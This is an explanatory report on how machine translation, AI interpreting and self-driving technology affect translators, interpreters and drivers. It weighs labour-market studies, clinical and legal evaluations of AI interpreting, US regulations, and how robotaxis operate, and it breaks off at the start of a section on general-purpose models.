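Legal texts are the clearest case for hiring a translator, because the work requires knowledge of two legal systems as well as two languages. Barbara Leon, a freelancer in Spain, gave Understanding AI the example of a trust, in which one person holds property for another. In 2023 ChatGPT translated the word on its own as *confianza*, which means confidence. A current assistant that sees the whole document is unlikely to make that mistake. But Leon counts 20 or 30 ways to render the legal idea in Spanish, and choosing among them involves advice as well as translation, because the choice depends on what the document has to achieve and where.

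Briva-Iglesias and Dogru (2025), in *AI agents may be worth the hype but not the resources (yet)*, had professionals with more than ten years' experience rate machine translations of a 537-word contract and a short news text. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 3.92 out of 4 in Spanish and 3.94 in Catalan for how faithfully it conveyed the meaning, against 3.81 and 3.56 for Google Translate. These scores are high, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. But the raters did not score a human translation for comparison, and a translation can average 3.9 across a couple of pages and still contain a clause that gives the wrong party the right to cancel.

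*AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026) reports that legal translators in public institutions rely mainly on translation memories, which are databases of earlier translations. They post-edit machine output selectively, particularly for legally binding documents.

*Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 19 professionals in early 2026. The legal and medical translators among them cared most about consistency and literal accuracy. A wrong dose in a leaflet can injure somebody, and a 2024 US federal rule required health providers that take federal money to have a qualified human translator review machine translations when accuracy was essential.

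A publisher of novels buys one translator's interpretation of a book and the voice that conveys it. One translator told Chechelnitsky and colleagues that they research an author's life and style before starting. That research may matter less for a thriller that readers finish in an afternoon, and literary translators also face competition from cheaper substitutes. The same paper cites a British survey by the Society of Authors in which 36% of translators reported losing work to AI.

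For some documents, the law or an official requires a translation by a named person. Someone applying for a visa, a university place or a divorce abroad often needs a certified or sworn translation of a birth certificate or court order. In Spain and Germany, a ministry or a court authorises individual translators, whose signature and stamp give the translation official standing. The US immigration service is less strict about who translates, but the translator must certify in writing that the translation is complete and accurate and that they are competent to translate. In Quebec, only translators who have qualified for the title may call themselves "certified translators".

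A chatbot cannot supply that signature, because it is not a person who could lose a title or face a complaint. But a sworn translator who signs is vouching for the finished text, not necessarily claiming to have written the first draft. The translator can often start from machine output, check it and sign. A person remains accountable, as Hydari and Muzaffar's theory predicts for work that is hard to check, while the machine does much of the writing.

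How much post-editing saves the client depends on how carefully the translator checks. In the earlier invented example of a contract with 10,000 at stake, the full cost was 120 with a translator who charged 100, and 502 with a chatbot. If the translator post-edits for 60 and is just as careful and as well insured, the full cost falls to 80. If the lower fee makes the translator hurry and the rate of serious errors rises from 1% to 3%, the full cost goes back up to 120.

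### What has happened to translators' jobs

The most careful long-run study is a 2025 paper by Pedro Llanos-Paredes and Carl Benedikt Frey of Oxford University. They compared 695 local labour markets in the United States from 2010, the year the Google Translate phone app came out, and found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. They also found that better machine translation reduced employers' demand for skills in Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German.

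Frey, in *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*, estimates the effect at about 28,000 fewer new jobs for translators and interpreters between 2010 and 2023 than there would otherwise have been. The figure refers to jobs that were never created, not to dismissals. For comparison, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 69,400 translators and interpreters in 2021, according to Understanding AI.

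A simple comparison of places could mislead, because a loss of translators can increase use of Google Translate. People in a town that is losing its translators for some other reason may turn to the app because there is nobody left to ask. Economists deal with this by using an instrumental variable, which is something that affects use of the app but has no other connection with translators' jobs.

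A phone company might bring fast mobile data to some towns two years early only because it already had masts there. More people in those towns would then use the translation app. If translator jobs also grew more slowly there, the app would be the likely cause, since the local translation trade did not influence where the masts stood. Researchers estimate the effect using only the differences in app use that the early network explains. The method fails if the early network (the instrument) affects translators by another route, for example by making it easier to hire translators abroad.

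Llanos-Paredes and Frey's result held up when they used an instrumental variable and in placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, so their study is good evidence that machine translation slowed the growth of translation jobs. The 28,000 figure is less certain because it extends differences between places to the whole country. Such a comparison leaves out anything that affected every town equally, and translation is easy to buy from elsewhere, as when a client in Denver hires a translator in Lisbon.

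Frey measured adoption by regional interest in Google Translate, which is only an indirect measure of how much people used it at work. The jobs figure also combines translators with interpreters, whose work the app threatened less. ChatGPT existed for only about the last year of the period, so the study mostly describes the effect of older, weaker machine translation.

More recent figures look worse for translators. The Financial Times reports that translators and interpreters' share of US employment has fallen almost 20% from its peak, and that their typical pay is now consistently below the economy-wide average for the first time. Those figures leave out freelancers. On the major online marketplaces, new translation projects fell almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, according to an index from the Oxford Internet Institute.

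Neither figure comes with a comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the fall AI caused. Clients may also have posted fewer projects because online hiring settled down after the pandemic. *AI and Jobs* (2023) matches freelance translators with similar freelancers in construction design, a field the researchers treated as a baseline for work outside ChatGPT's reach. The number of translation jobs that freelancers accepted fell by 9.0% on average after ChatGPT's release. That is much smaller than 50%, but the study covers an earlier period and counts jobs per freelancer instead of new projects.

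Older evidence from freelance platforms suggests that routine translation jobs are lost first. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* reports that when Google introduced neural translation for some languages before others, freelancers lost work in the languages it covered, and standardised jobs suffered more than creative ones. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a study of the Google Translate rollout that found a 13–20% drop in routine translation jobs. Both findings rely on platform data about the same company's product, so they are not fully independent.

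### Why losing the hard part of a job lowers pay

"Expertise" (2025), by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, offers an explanation for falling pay. It treats a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which need scarce skills. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining job is harder and fewer people can do it, so pay tends to rise while employment falls. If a machine takes over the hard tasks, more people can do the remaining job, so pay tends to fall while employment rises.

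Autor and Thompson tested this using four decades of US data. Accounting clerks, for example, lost much of their routine record-keeping to computers and were left with the problems that needed judgement. Their pay rose as their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost some of the more skilled parts of their work, and their pay fell while their numbers grew.

Translators fitted the second pattern for years. Between 2010 and 2021, the number of translators and interpreters in the United States rose by 19%, while their median pay fell by 8%, from $60,357 to $55,483 in 2023 dollars, according to Understanding AI's calculations from official data. Since then, their share of employment has also fallen. This may still fit the model, because Autor and Thompson treat the amount of work as a separate influence on employment. When an agency stops paying for checking, there is less work to do, so the job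 does not attract more people even though it is easier.

Rawson's complaint raises an objection to this theory. If checking a machine translation thoroughly is harder than translating, then post-editing still needs an expert, and the theory would not predict lower pay. Pay may fall anyway because clients cannot tell a thorough check from a quick one. An agency can hire someone cheaper and deliver an equally fluent file, and any missed errors may surface much later or never. If so, doing the work well still takes an expert, but agencies no longer have to pay for one.

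AI has changed programmers' work at least as quickly as translators'. The Financial Times argues that typing out code was the laborious part of an experienced programmer's job. AI agents now do much of it, which leaves programmers more time to decide what to build and to coordinate with other people. For translators, however, finding the right way to express a meaning in another language was the skilled and satisfying part. AI now does that, and translators check the text it produces.

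In *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?*, Mao and Zheng (2026) surveyed 268 translators who used generative AI, most of whom worked between English and Chinese. Those who relied on it heavily for tasks needing expertise reported more harm to their professional identity, a measure that included job satisfaction and social status. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it cannot show that the AI use came before the harm.

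The contrast between the two trades is weaker for beginners. Junior programmers were often hired to write simple code, so a machine that writes simple code takes over most of their work. In translation, by contrast, AI can relieve people of a side task. A bilingual lawyer who sometimes has to translate a client's emails is glad to lose the chore, because translating was never the expert part of the job. Autor and Thompson make the general point that the same task can be the skilled part of one occupation and the routine part of another. Programmers' advantage will also last only as long as they still make the harder decisions.

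### More text, but not necessarily more work

Defenders of machine translation reply that cheaper translation lets people translate far more. Companies and governments produce billions of documents a year and translate only a tiny fraction into even one other language. Lommel told Understanding AI that the alternative to an imperfect translation is usually no translation. Clients used the discount on post-editing to order more translation, and Lommel's firm, CSA, estimated that worldwide revenue from language services grew by 23% after inflation between 2012 and 2022.

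The best evidence of the benefit to buyers comes from eBay, which began translating listings between English and Spanish automatically in 2014. *The 2020s Political Economy of Machine Translation* (2020) cites research that found a 17–21% rise in US exports through the site to Spanish-speaking Latin America. The effect was larger for cheap products and inexperienced buyers. Sellers of items like phone cases would not have hired a translator for each listing, so nearly all of this translation would not otherwise have been done. Clumsy translations did little harm because buyers could see a photograph.

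Translators share in the growth only if they correct enough extra text to make up for lower rates. If post-editing pays half as much per word, they need to correct twice as many words to earn the same. At the subtitling agency that went from $5 to $1.50 a minute, they would need to correct more than three times as much video. Text that nobody checks adds nothing to their income. For a time, total demand appeared to keep up. *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), from the employment data company Lightcast, found no drop in job postings for language professionals. Recent US employment figures suggest that demand is no longer keeping up.

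Translation companies can grow without hiring more translators, since they also need people to run the systems and manage the data. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* describes a splitting market, with lower-value work under threat while technology jobs in the language industry remain fairly healthy. Frey expects small businesses in cities such as Nairobi and Dhaka to gain too, because machine translation can help them bid for contracts abroad. But freelancers in lower-income countries also earned money from the online translation work that is now disappearing, and some of them may live in the same cities as the businesses that gain.

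## Live interpreting

An interpreter translates live speech and gets one attempt, while a translator can reread a sentence before delivering it. In clinics, interpreters usually work consecutively, waiting for the speaker to pause before repeating the message in the other language. At conferences, they usually work simultaneously, talking a few seconds behind the speaker. AI products now offer both kinds of interpreting.

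### How an early mistake carries forward

Most commercial products run three programs in sequence. Speech recognition turns the speaker's voice into text, machine translation turns that text into another language, and speech synthesis reads the result aloud. Each program works only with the output of the one before it, so a speech recognition error can carry through to the translation even when the translation program makes no mistakes.

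*Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) collects examples from five commercial products that translated English speech into Chinese text. In one interview, the speaker mentioned "engineering leads" at Anthropic who no longer write code. One product transcribed "leads" as "leaks" and put a question mark after "who". The resulting Chinese text described a leak of engineering information, followed by a question about who was responsible. A human interpreter might also mishear the word, but would probably notice that a leak made no sense in a sentence about people who have stopped writing code.

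Another product combined the words of two speakers. The guest said "thank you for having me" and the host replied "Not at all", but the Chinese translation had the guest thanking the host for not making them attend in person. None of the five products separated the speakers in its output.

Errors can also arise after transcription. When the speaker described the steady "march" of AI progress, four of the five products translated the word as the month of March. No human interpreter made this mistake.

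Ding and a second experienced interpreter compared each product's major errors with the English transcript on its screen to see which ones began in speech recognition. In a prepared speech, speech recognition caused between 62.5% and 87.9% of each product's major errors. In the interview, it caused 94% and 83% in the two weakest products but only 18% and 27% in two of the strongest. Better speech recognition would therefore remove most of the serious mistakes in a prepared speech, but the best products would still make most of theirs in a conversation.

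The translation step can work very well when it receives clean text. For *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 heart and lung consultations in Taiwan. They gave ChatGPT, running the older model GPT-4o, typed transcripts that labelled each speaker, and told it the type of clinic. Eight medical interpreters rated the accuracy of 40 exchanges from 0 to 5. ChatGPT's median score was 5, while Google Translate and UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app, each had a median of 2.

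Chao and colleagues left out exchanges that all three systems had translated identically, which probably widened the gap. They also did not have an interpreter translate the same exchanges for comparison. ChatGPT received text with every word spelled correctly and attributed to the right person, but a system listening through a microphone in a busy clinic could mishear words or confuse speakers.

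### A prepared speech and an interview

Ding also compared the five products with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students. They all worked from recordings of a 2023 speech by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and a January 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Ding split each recording into two parts and counted errors, treating five minor errors as one major error.

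| Recording | Errors by the best product | Interpreters it beat, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, first part | 7.0 | 22 |
| Speech, second part | 7.0 | 21 |
| Interview, first part | 14.4 | 3 |
| Interview, second part | 14.4 | 10 |

On the two parts of the interview, the professionals averaged 7.9 and 9.1 errors, a little over half as many as the best product.

Even where the totals were close, the types of error differed. In the second part of the speech, the best product seriously distorted the meaning four times but left out no minor details. The eight best interpreters averaged 1.2 serious distortions, and each typically dropped about ten minor details or items from lists. Under time pressure, good interpreters leave out details to preserve the main message. Serious distortions are riskier than missing details because they misinform listeners, who have no way of telling. Ding did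 not test listeners, so this difference in risk is an inference from the errors.

One speech and one interview are too few to show how much spontaneity matters. The interview was also faster than the speech, at about 170 words a minute against 140, and had two speakers. The interpreters could not prepare, though they had an automatic transcript on screen for half of their performances. The products date from February 2026, and Ding excluded Google's and OpenAI's live translation models because they did not meet the study's selection criteria. But the result matters for the trade, since 13 of the 14 professionals said at least about half of their usual work was unscripted.

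### Speech-to-speech models and delay

Some newer models translate speech in one language directly into speech in another. In principle, they can use information that a transcript loses, such as a rising tone that marks a question.

So far, the evidence does not favour either design overall. Koudounas, Futami and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models*, tested 1,248 combinations of system and language, including chains and single models. No design was best at everything. The best and worst systems were only a few points apart on translation quality, but more than 30% apart on how natural the voice sounded and how well it resembled the original speaker. These tests used finished recordings, so they did not measure how well the systems handle live speech. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) reports that chains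 performed best in the 2025 contest of a leading conference on spoken language translation.

With live speech, a system must also decide how long to wait before translating. In the German sentence *Ich habe den Arzt gestern nicht angerufen* ("I did not call the doctor yesterday"), the words for "not" and "called" come last. A system that starts speaking English after *Arzt* has to guess both. One that waits for the end of the sentence will be right more often but will fall further behind the speaker.

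*A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Xue, Ouyang and Li, 2026) measured the trade-off between delay and quality. When translating German clips of about 45 seconds into English, the speech-to-speech model Hibiki-Zero ran 3.3 seconds behind on average and scored 79.5 on an automatic measure of translation quality. ByteDance's speech-to-speech product, Seed LiveInterpret 2.0, ran 5.9 seconds behind and scored 88.6.

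The delay grew on longer talks. Seed averaged 9.4 seconds behind when translating ten-minute English talks into Japanese, but that average excludes anything it said after the talk ended. Japanese translations usually take longer to say than the English, and by the end of a talk the lag exceeded 200 seconds. Chinese translations are usually shorter than the English, and Seed kept up with those talks. A human interpreter who falls behind can summarise to catch up.

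Consecutive systems wait until the speaker has finished. In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) report an average delay of 9.7 seconds per message for LingualAI, a clinic app that works as a chain. They consider that a normal pause in a conversation, which seems generous. One of their scripted visits had only 11 lines, and at that rate the doctor and patient would spend nearly two minutes waiting.

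### What phones and earbuds offer

Google Translate now gives anyone with a phone continuous spoken translation. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* describes a speech-to-speech model that recognises more than 70 languages, keeps the speaker's intonation and stays "a few seconds behind". Users can listen through any headphones or, according to Kapur (2026) in *Google Translate rolls out new upgrades for iOS and Android*, hold the phone to their ear as in an ordinary call. More than a third of live translation sessions last longer than five minutes, so people use the feature for more than asking directions.

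OpenAI sells a similar model to software developers. According to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*, it translates from more than 70 languages but into only 13, so a doctor could use it to understand some patients but not to answer them. The Next Web (2026) reports a price of $0.034 a minute, or about a dollar for half an hour.

Apple's Live Translation plays the translation through AirPods. If the other person has no compatible earbuds, they have to read or hear the translated reply on the user's iPhone, according to Apple's *Use Live Translation with your AirPods*. The feature costs nothing extra but needs recent hardware. When it launched in 2025, it required an iPhone 15 Pro or later and certain AirPods models, according to Cult of Mac, and it covered only English, French, German, Spanish and Portuguese. Apple planned to add Japanese, Korean, Italian and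 Chinese in the next update.

Independent reviewers have mostly liked Apple's version for travel. For *We tested Apple's Live Translation feature*, the British consumer organisation Which? tried it with four bilingual speakers. The reviewers called it generally accurate apart from some grammatical slips, but found it distracting to hear the speaker and the translation at once. For The Star's *Can Apple's AirPod translation get you through Tokyo?* (2025), a reporter used it around the city. It worked well in quiet one-to-one conversations, in a sushi class and on a tour of a crowded fish market, but less well in busy stations and bars and with people who spoke quickly.

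These were small, informal tests of a product that has probably changed since. A misunderstanding on a food tour does little harm. Most travellers would never have hired an interpreter, so this is mainly a new use of AI rather than a replacement for interpreters. Medical appointments are a harder test, because an interpreter is often necessary and mistakes can do harm.

### Scripted visits in English and Spanish

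LingualAI comes from the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston, where Singh and several colleagues work. They wrote three ear, nose and throat consultations totaling 33 lines, 18 for the clinician and 15 for the patient. Two pairs of native speakers acted them out. LingualAI and two certified medical interpreters each translated every line, and nine bilingual clinicians rated the audio from 1 to 5 without being told whether it came from LingualAI or an interpreter.

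Singh and colleagues ran a non-inferiority test, which checked whether LingualAI was close enough to the interpreters rather than whether it was better. They decided in advance to accept a gap of at most 0.30 points. Nine raters and 33 lines give only an estimate of the gap, so LingualAI passed on a given quality only if the upper end of the plausible range was also below 0.30.

| Quality | Average gap behind interpreters | Upper end of range | Passed |
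|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 0.07 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Meaning | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 0.14 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Vocabulary | 0.18 | 0.32 | No |
| Cultural appropriateness | 0.39 | 0.64 | No |
| Clarity | 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| Clinical confidence | 0.61 | 0.84 | No |
| Fluency | 1.13 | 1.49 | No |

On vocabulary, the average gap of 0.18 was well under the limit, but the true gap could plausibly have been as large as 0.32, so LingualAI failed. It failed on grammar for the same reason. It was plainly worse on fluency, averaging 3.72 against 4.86 for the interpreters. The raters noticed monotonous delivery and misplaced pauses in lines such as "Are you still doing the Budesonide irrigations?"

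The raters often disagreed, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They had no joint training, and some dropped out as they tired of the task, leaving eight for the first script, seven for the second and four for the third. Some probably recognised the synthetic voice, which may have lowered LingualAI's scores, especially for delivery. When Singh and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.20 and dropped the third script, only terminology still passed. The result for meaning therefore depends on accepting a gap of 0.30.

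As with the ratings of translated contracts, a high average can hide a dangerous error. If LingualAI had translated 32 lines perfectly but got one medicine dose so wrong that every rater gave that line 1 out of 5, its average would have been only 0.12 below a perfect score. Singh and colleagues looked for errors separately and found that most of the remaining ones concerned delivery, not meaning. But their actors spoke prepared lines clearly, in one specialty and in one of the best-resourced language pairs. Singh and colleagues conclude that LingualAI could help when no interpreter is available but should not replace certified interpreters.

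### Real doctors' speech in six languages

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 14 passages of doctors' speech from real appointments. The passages averaged 78.5 words, covered topics such as blood pressure, diabetes and knee pain, and included "um", repetition and unfinished sentences. A researcher read each one into Google Translate on an iPhone, once for each of six languages, while qualified interpreters translated the original recordings. Professional translators who had not seen the English then turned every version back into English, and researchers marked the differences. A clinician who did not know which version was which judged whether each error could affect a patient's care.

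Google Translate made a clinically significant error in 28 of 84 translations (33.3%), compared with four (4.8%) for the interpreters. It changed the start of one patient instruction from "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" to "If you don't have a headache every morning". It also turned an explanation of autoimmune disease, in which the body attacks itself, into advice about "self-prevention".

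| Language | Google Translate: passages with a clinically significant error, out of 14 | Interpreters: the same |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |

Feinberg and colleagues grouped Spanish and Vietnamese as common languages in their area and the other four as less common. Arabic was in the second group because few of these clinics' patients speak it, though it has hundreds of millions of speakers worldwide. The app's error rate was 14.3% in the common languages and 42.9% in the less common ones. The same gap appeared in written translation, where Estonian and Icelandic scored well below Chinese and Japanese, but here the errors could affect a patient's treatment.

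The design has several weaknesses. Reading the passages aloud again probably helped the app by removing the background noise and the doctor's own delivery. It may also have hurt the app by flattening the pauses and emphasis that show where a sentence ends. Doctors who use such an app can speak in short sentences, but these passages ran to as many as 140 words. The interpreters worked from recordings, which they may have been able to replay.

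After checking that they agreed on a sample of 20 passages, the two researchers seem to have divided the rest, with one marking the app's translations and the other the interpreters'. If one marked more strictly, that would look like a difference between the app and the interpreters. The clinician reviewed only passages that the researchers had marked as partly or totally wrong. Yet the published table shows more clinical errors than language errors for Burmese and Swahili, which makes sense only if the language count leaves out partly wrong passages.

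The test statistics in the abstract do not match those in the results, and are larger than a paired test on the published counts could produce. The error rates are a better guide, but they are based on so few passages that a single extra error changes the rate for one language by seven percentage points.

The interpreters also varied in quality. The Amharic interpreter made three of their four clinically significant errors, as well as language errors in nine of 14 passages. All the interpreters had shown that they were bilingual and completed a four-week course, but none had national certification.

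These problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap of 28 percentage points. The two clinic studies are compatible because Singh and colleagues averaged ratings of how a specialised system handled clear, scripted lines, while Feinberg and colleagues counted dangerous mistakes by a consumer app on untidy speech. In Spanish, which both studied, Google Translate's two errors in 14 passages would still worry a doctor. If errors occur independently at that rate, a visit with five such passages has a more than 50% chance of at least one error.

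### Which conversations patients will trust to AI

Researchers at a Boston hospital showed 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients two simulated post-surgery appointments, one interpreted by AI and one by a human over video. Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence for Language Access in Surgical Care* (2026), the hospital group's own summary, reports that the patients liked AI for routine or urgent matters because it was quick, convenient and private. They preferred the human interpreter, whom they saw as more empathetic and more aware of cultural nuance, for emotional, complicated or high-stakes conversations. They worried that AI would not understand dialects, but also complained of technical delays with video.

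Those patients were watching simulations, and 23 people from one health system cannot represent all patients. But their division of the work is close to what some clinicians recommend. In *Beyond translation*, Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI can handle scheduling and general information with basic checks. For routine discharge instructions and standard education materials, staff should check the translation and ask patients to repeat the message in their own words (teach-back). They say consent, complex diagnoses, mental health and end-of-life conversations need a professional interpreter. They add that the evidence on live interpreting is sparse, since most studies of AI in health care test written translation.

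A conversation can move from one category to another without warning, as when a patient rescheduling an appointment mentions that the new tablets make them faint. LingualAI's developers propose that the app pass the conversation to a certified interpreter when the stakes are high, its confidence is low or a user asks. Their study did not test this handover. It may work when a mumbled sentence produces a low confidence score, but less well for a fluent mistake like the "engineering leaks", which nobody in the room would notice.

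### US rules for clinics

In the United States, the law limits how far a clinic can rely on AI. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act require health providers that take federal money to give patients with limited English meaningful access to care, including free language help. Section 1557 also bars providers from using unqualified interpreters, and generally from relying on children or other relatives to interpret clinical conversations.

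The 2024 federal rule calls for a qualified translator to review critical machine translations, but it covers only text. A live conversation leaves no time for such a review, as Haynes (2026) points out in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, so the same safeguard cannot simply be applied to speech.

According to Haynes, neither federal nor California rules accepted AI as a stand-alone substitute for a qualified medical interpreter as of March 2026. The US health department allows AI to supplement but not replace a human in clinical, legal or consent-related conversations, and may allow it in administrative ones. Singh and colleagues described the federal position similarly in May 2026. A qualified interpreter does not need national certification, so the interpreters in Feinberg's study could meet the standard.

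Enforcement changes more easily than the law itself. The first Trump administration weakened the Section 1557 rules, and the Biden administration restored most of them in 2024. In 2025 President Trump issued an executive order making English the official language, and his administration's AI plan favoured deregulation. An executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress, but a government that gives language access less priority may investigate fewer complaints.

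The rules also do not define which conversations are "critical", so each clinic has to decide. Some have become cautious, such as Asian Health Services in Oakland, California, which uses AI to draft written translations but leaves all interpreting to people. The start-up No Barrier, however, told Haynes that more than 150 sites in 12 states use its AI interpreter, and customers of another, Opalite, use its product in clinical discussions with human interpreters on call. Opalite cites a study with Johns Hopkins Medicine in which its translations were better than those of certified interpreters.

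Privacy law is another obstacle to using a phone. US health privacy law requires an agreement that Google does not sign for its free Translate app and Apple does not sign for its translation features. A doctor who uses either with a patient may break the law even if the translation is accurate.

### Courts

When a witness testifies in Spanish in a US federal court, the official record normally contains only the interpreter's English, so the interpreter's words become the evidence. The Court Interpreters Act of 1978 requires federal courts to use certified or otherwise qualified interpreters in cases the government brings. The Federal Rules of Evidence require interpreters to swear or affirm that they will translate truthfully. Software cannot take an oath, and a lawyer cannot question it about why it chose a particular word. European Union law gives suspects in criminal cases a right to free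 interpreting good enough to protect the fairness of the trial.

Court interpreters also have less freedom than conference interpreters. They are supposed to keep a witness's hesitations, repetitions and vague phrases, because a jury may judge the witness by them. Leaving out minor details, as the best interpreters in Ding's study did, would be a fault in court. Machines omit less, but the products distorted unscripted speech the most, and witnesses rarely read from a prepared text.

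In 2017 a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate instead of an interpreter to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car. The app produced *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, which literally means "Can I find the car?" In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a federal judge ruled that the driver had not validly consented and excluded the drugs the trooper had found. A current assistant would probably translate the question correctly, but a court would still have to decide whether the driver had understood it, without an interpreter to testify.

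### When there is no interpreter

Supporters of AI interpreting reply that these comparisons use the wrong standard, because many patients never get a qualified interpreter. About 25 million people in the United States speak English less than very well. Contra Costa Health, a public health system in California, has 11 full-time interpreters for its hospitals, clinics and detention facilities, and nights are especially hard to cover. Its staff told Haynes that some emergency and maternity patients speak languages that the system cannot cover even with LanguageLine, the largest telephone interpreting company.

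In that situation, the usual alternatives are a relative, a staff member who knows some of the language, or gestures. Feinberg and colleagues cite research showing that untrained interpreters make more clinically significant errors than professionals. Kokorelias and colleagues report that any language help improves patients' understanding compared with improvised efforts, but their evidence is a study of written discharge instructions. The supporters' argument depends on how AI compares with a relative or with no help at all, and neither of the two clinic studies tested this.

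An app can also make a bad conversation look like a good one. Feinberg and colleagues cite a study of live voice translation in which health workers believed they had achieved their goal in over 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the communication in only 54%. People may be less aware of possible misunderstandings when a translation is fluent than when they rely on gestures. Teach-back, in which patients repeat instructions in their own words, is a partial remedy. If a patient replies that they will take the tablets only on mornings without a headache, the doctor can spot the mistake, provided the app translates the reply correctly.

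The argument is strongest for a Spanish speaker who arrives at night when the telephone line is busy, because the app works best in Spanish and interpreters exist but none is available. It is weaker for the languages hardest to cover. Contra Costa's patients include speakers of Khmu, a language of Laos and its neighbours, and of Mayan languages. Khmu has far less recorded speech than Swahili, and Google Translate made a clinically significant error in half of the Swahili passages.

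Cost makes AI attractive even where interpreters are available. Haynes gives typical telephone rates of about $2 to $5 a minute, or $20 to $50 for a ten-minute conversation. Singh and colleagues put the same conversation at $6.90 to $10.60 with an interpreter by phone or video, and at 3 to 4 cents with LingualAI. If a conversation contains one explanation like those in Feinberg's study, and a free app is 28.5 percentage points more likely than an interpreter to get it dangerously wrong, then at Haynes's rates the interpreter is worth the fee when such an error does more than about $70 to $175 of harm on average. One unnecessary emergency visit would cost far more.

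In US health care, however, the patient does not choose between the two prices, because the clinic or health plan pays for the interpreter and saves money by using an app. The patient suffers most of the harm from a bad translation and has difficulty noticing it. A traveller who uses AirPods to order dinner pays for the device and suffers the effects of its mistakes, so there is less need for a rule about who must interpret.

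## Driving

A traveller can ask a general-purpose assistant for the quickest way from the airport to a hotel, or whether it is legal to turn right on red. If the assistant connects to a ride-hailing app, it can also book the car. The assistant only advises and arranges, and the traveller bears the consequences of its mistakes. A visitor to New York City who turns right on red because a chatbot wrongly advised it is still liable for the fine.

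Driving requires carrying out actions in real time. At 30 miles an hour a car covers about 13 metres every second, and Britain's Highway Code gives its stopping distance as 23 metres. If an assistant took two seconds to reply, the car would travel 27 metres before the assistant did anything. The assistant also can't operate the steering wheel or the brakes, and it usually runs in a data centre that the car may lose contact with in a tunnel. The self-driving cars that now carry passengers use specialised systems, with their own sensors and computers on board.

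### What satellite navigation did to taxi drivers

Software took over route-finding, part of a driver's expertise, long before it could drive. Since 1865 London's black-cab drivers have had to pass an examination called the Knowledge. Candidates memorise about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross, along with the hotels, theatres and hospitals on them, and recite routes to an examiner. Most need three or four years to prepare. Satellite navigation gives anybody with a phone a route in seconds and adjusts it for traffic, which few drivers can do from memory.

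Uber reached London in 2012. Its drivers hold private-hire licences, which do not require the Knowledge. London had about 65,000 licensed private-hire drivers in 2014 and almost 118,000 in 2017. The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026) puts the number at 105,000, and the number of black-cab drivers at nearly 15,000, down from about 25,000 in the mid-2010s.

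In the United States, self-employment in the taxi trade grew sharply between 2010 and 2016. Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey compared cities that Uber entered at different times and found no loss of conventional taxi jobs, but the earnings of drivers employed by taxi firms fell by about 10% relative to cities without Uber. Autor and Thompson's model of expertise predicts this combination of more drivers and lower pay when a machine takes over the part of a job that requires scarce skills.

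Navigation was only part of the change, however. Uber also matched drivers with passengers, set the fares and, in many cities, avoided the legal cap on the number of taxis, and the studies measure the combined effect. Passengers cannot easily judge the service, so they benefited from having the price fixed in advance and the route recorded on the phone, which left drivers little to gain from the detours that researchers caught taxi drivers taking. Black-cab drivers also kept the exclusive right to pick up passengers who hail them in the street in London, which no software affects.

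### How a robotaxi drives

When a robotaxi follows a cyclist towards a van parked at the kerb, its cameras pick out colours, signs and traffic lights. Lidar measures distances by timing the return of laser pulses, and radar measures speed and works well in rain. The software combines these readings, compares them with a detailed map, and labels one cluster of points as a cyclist and another as a van.

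Next, the software predicts what each road user will do. In a made-up example, it might give a 70% chance that the cyclist pulls out around the van and a 30% chance that the cyclist stops. It then compares possible paths for the car, such as slowing down behind the cyclist or passing with a wide gap, and scores them for safety, legality and comfort. It turns the best path into commands to the steering, brakes and motor. The software repeats this cycle many times a second, so it changes the plan quickly if the cyclist wobbles.

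Self-driving software cannot handle some situations alone, such as a firefighter waving traffic through a red light or roadworks closing a lane that the map shows. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has remote staff who look at the scene and send the car information or suggest a path, while the car keeps driving itself. Hubbard (2026) analysed figures from the state regulator in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* and reported that these staff helped 161,824 times in California between July and September 2026. That is about four times per 100 rides, or roughly once every 200 miles.

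Staff can answer driverless cars' requests for help as long as the requests are spread out. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some asked staff to confirm it, and so many requests came in at once that cars waited in the junctions.

### Where general-purpose models come in

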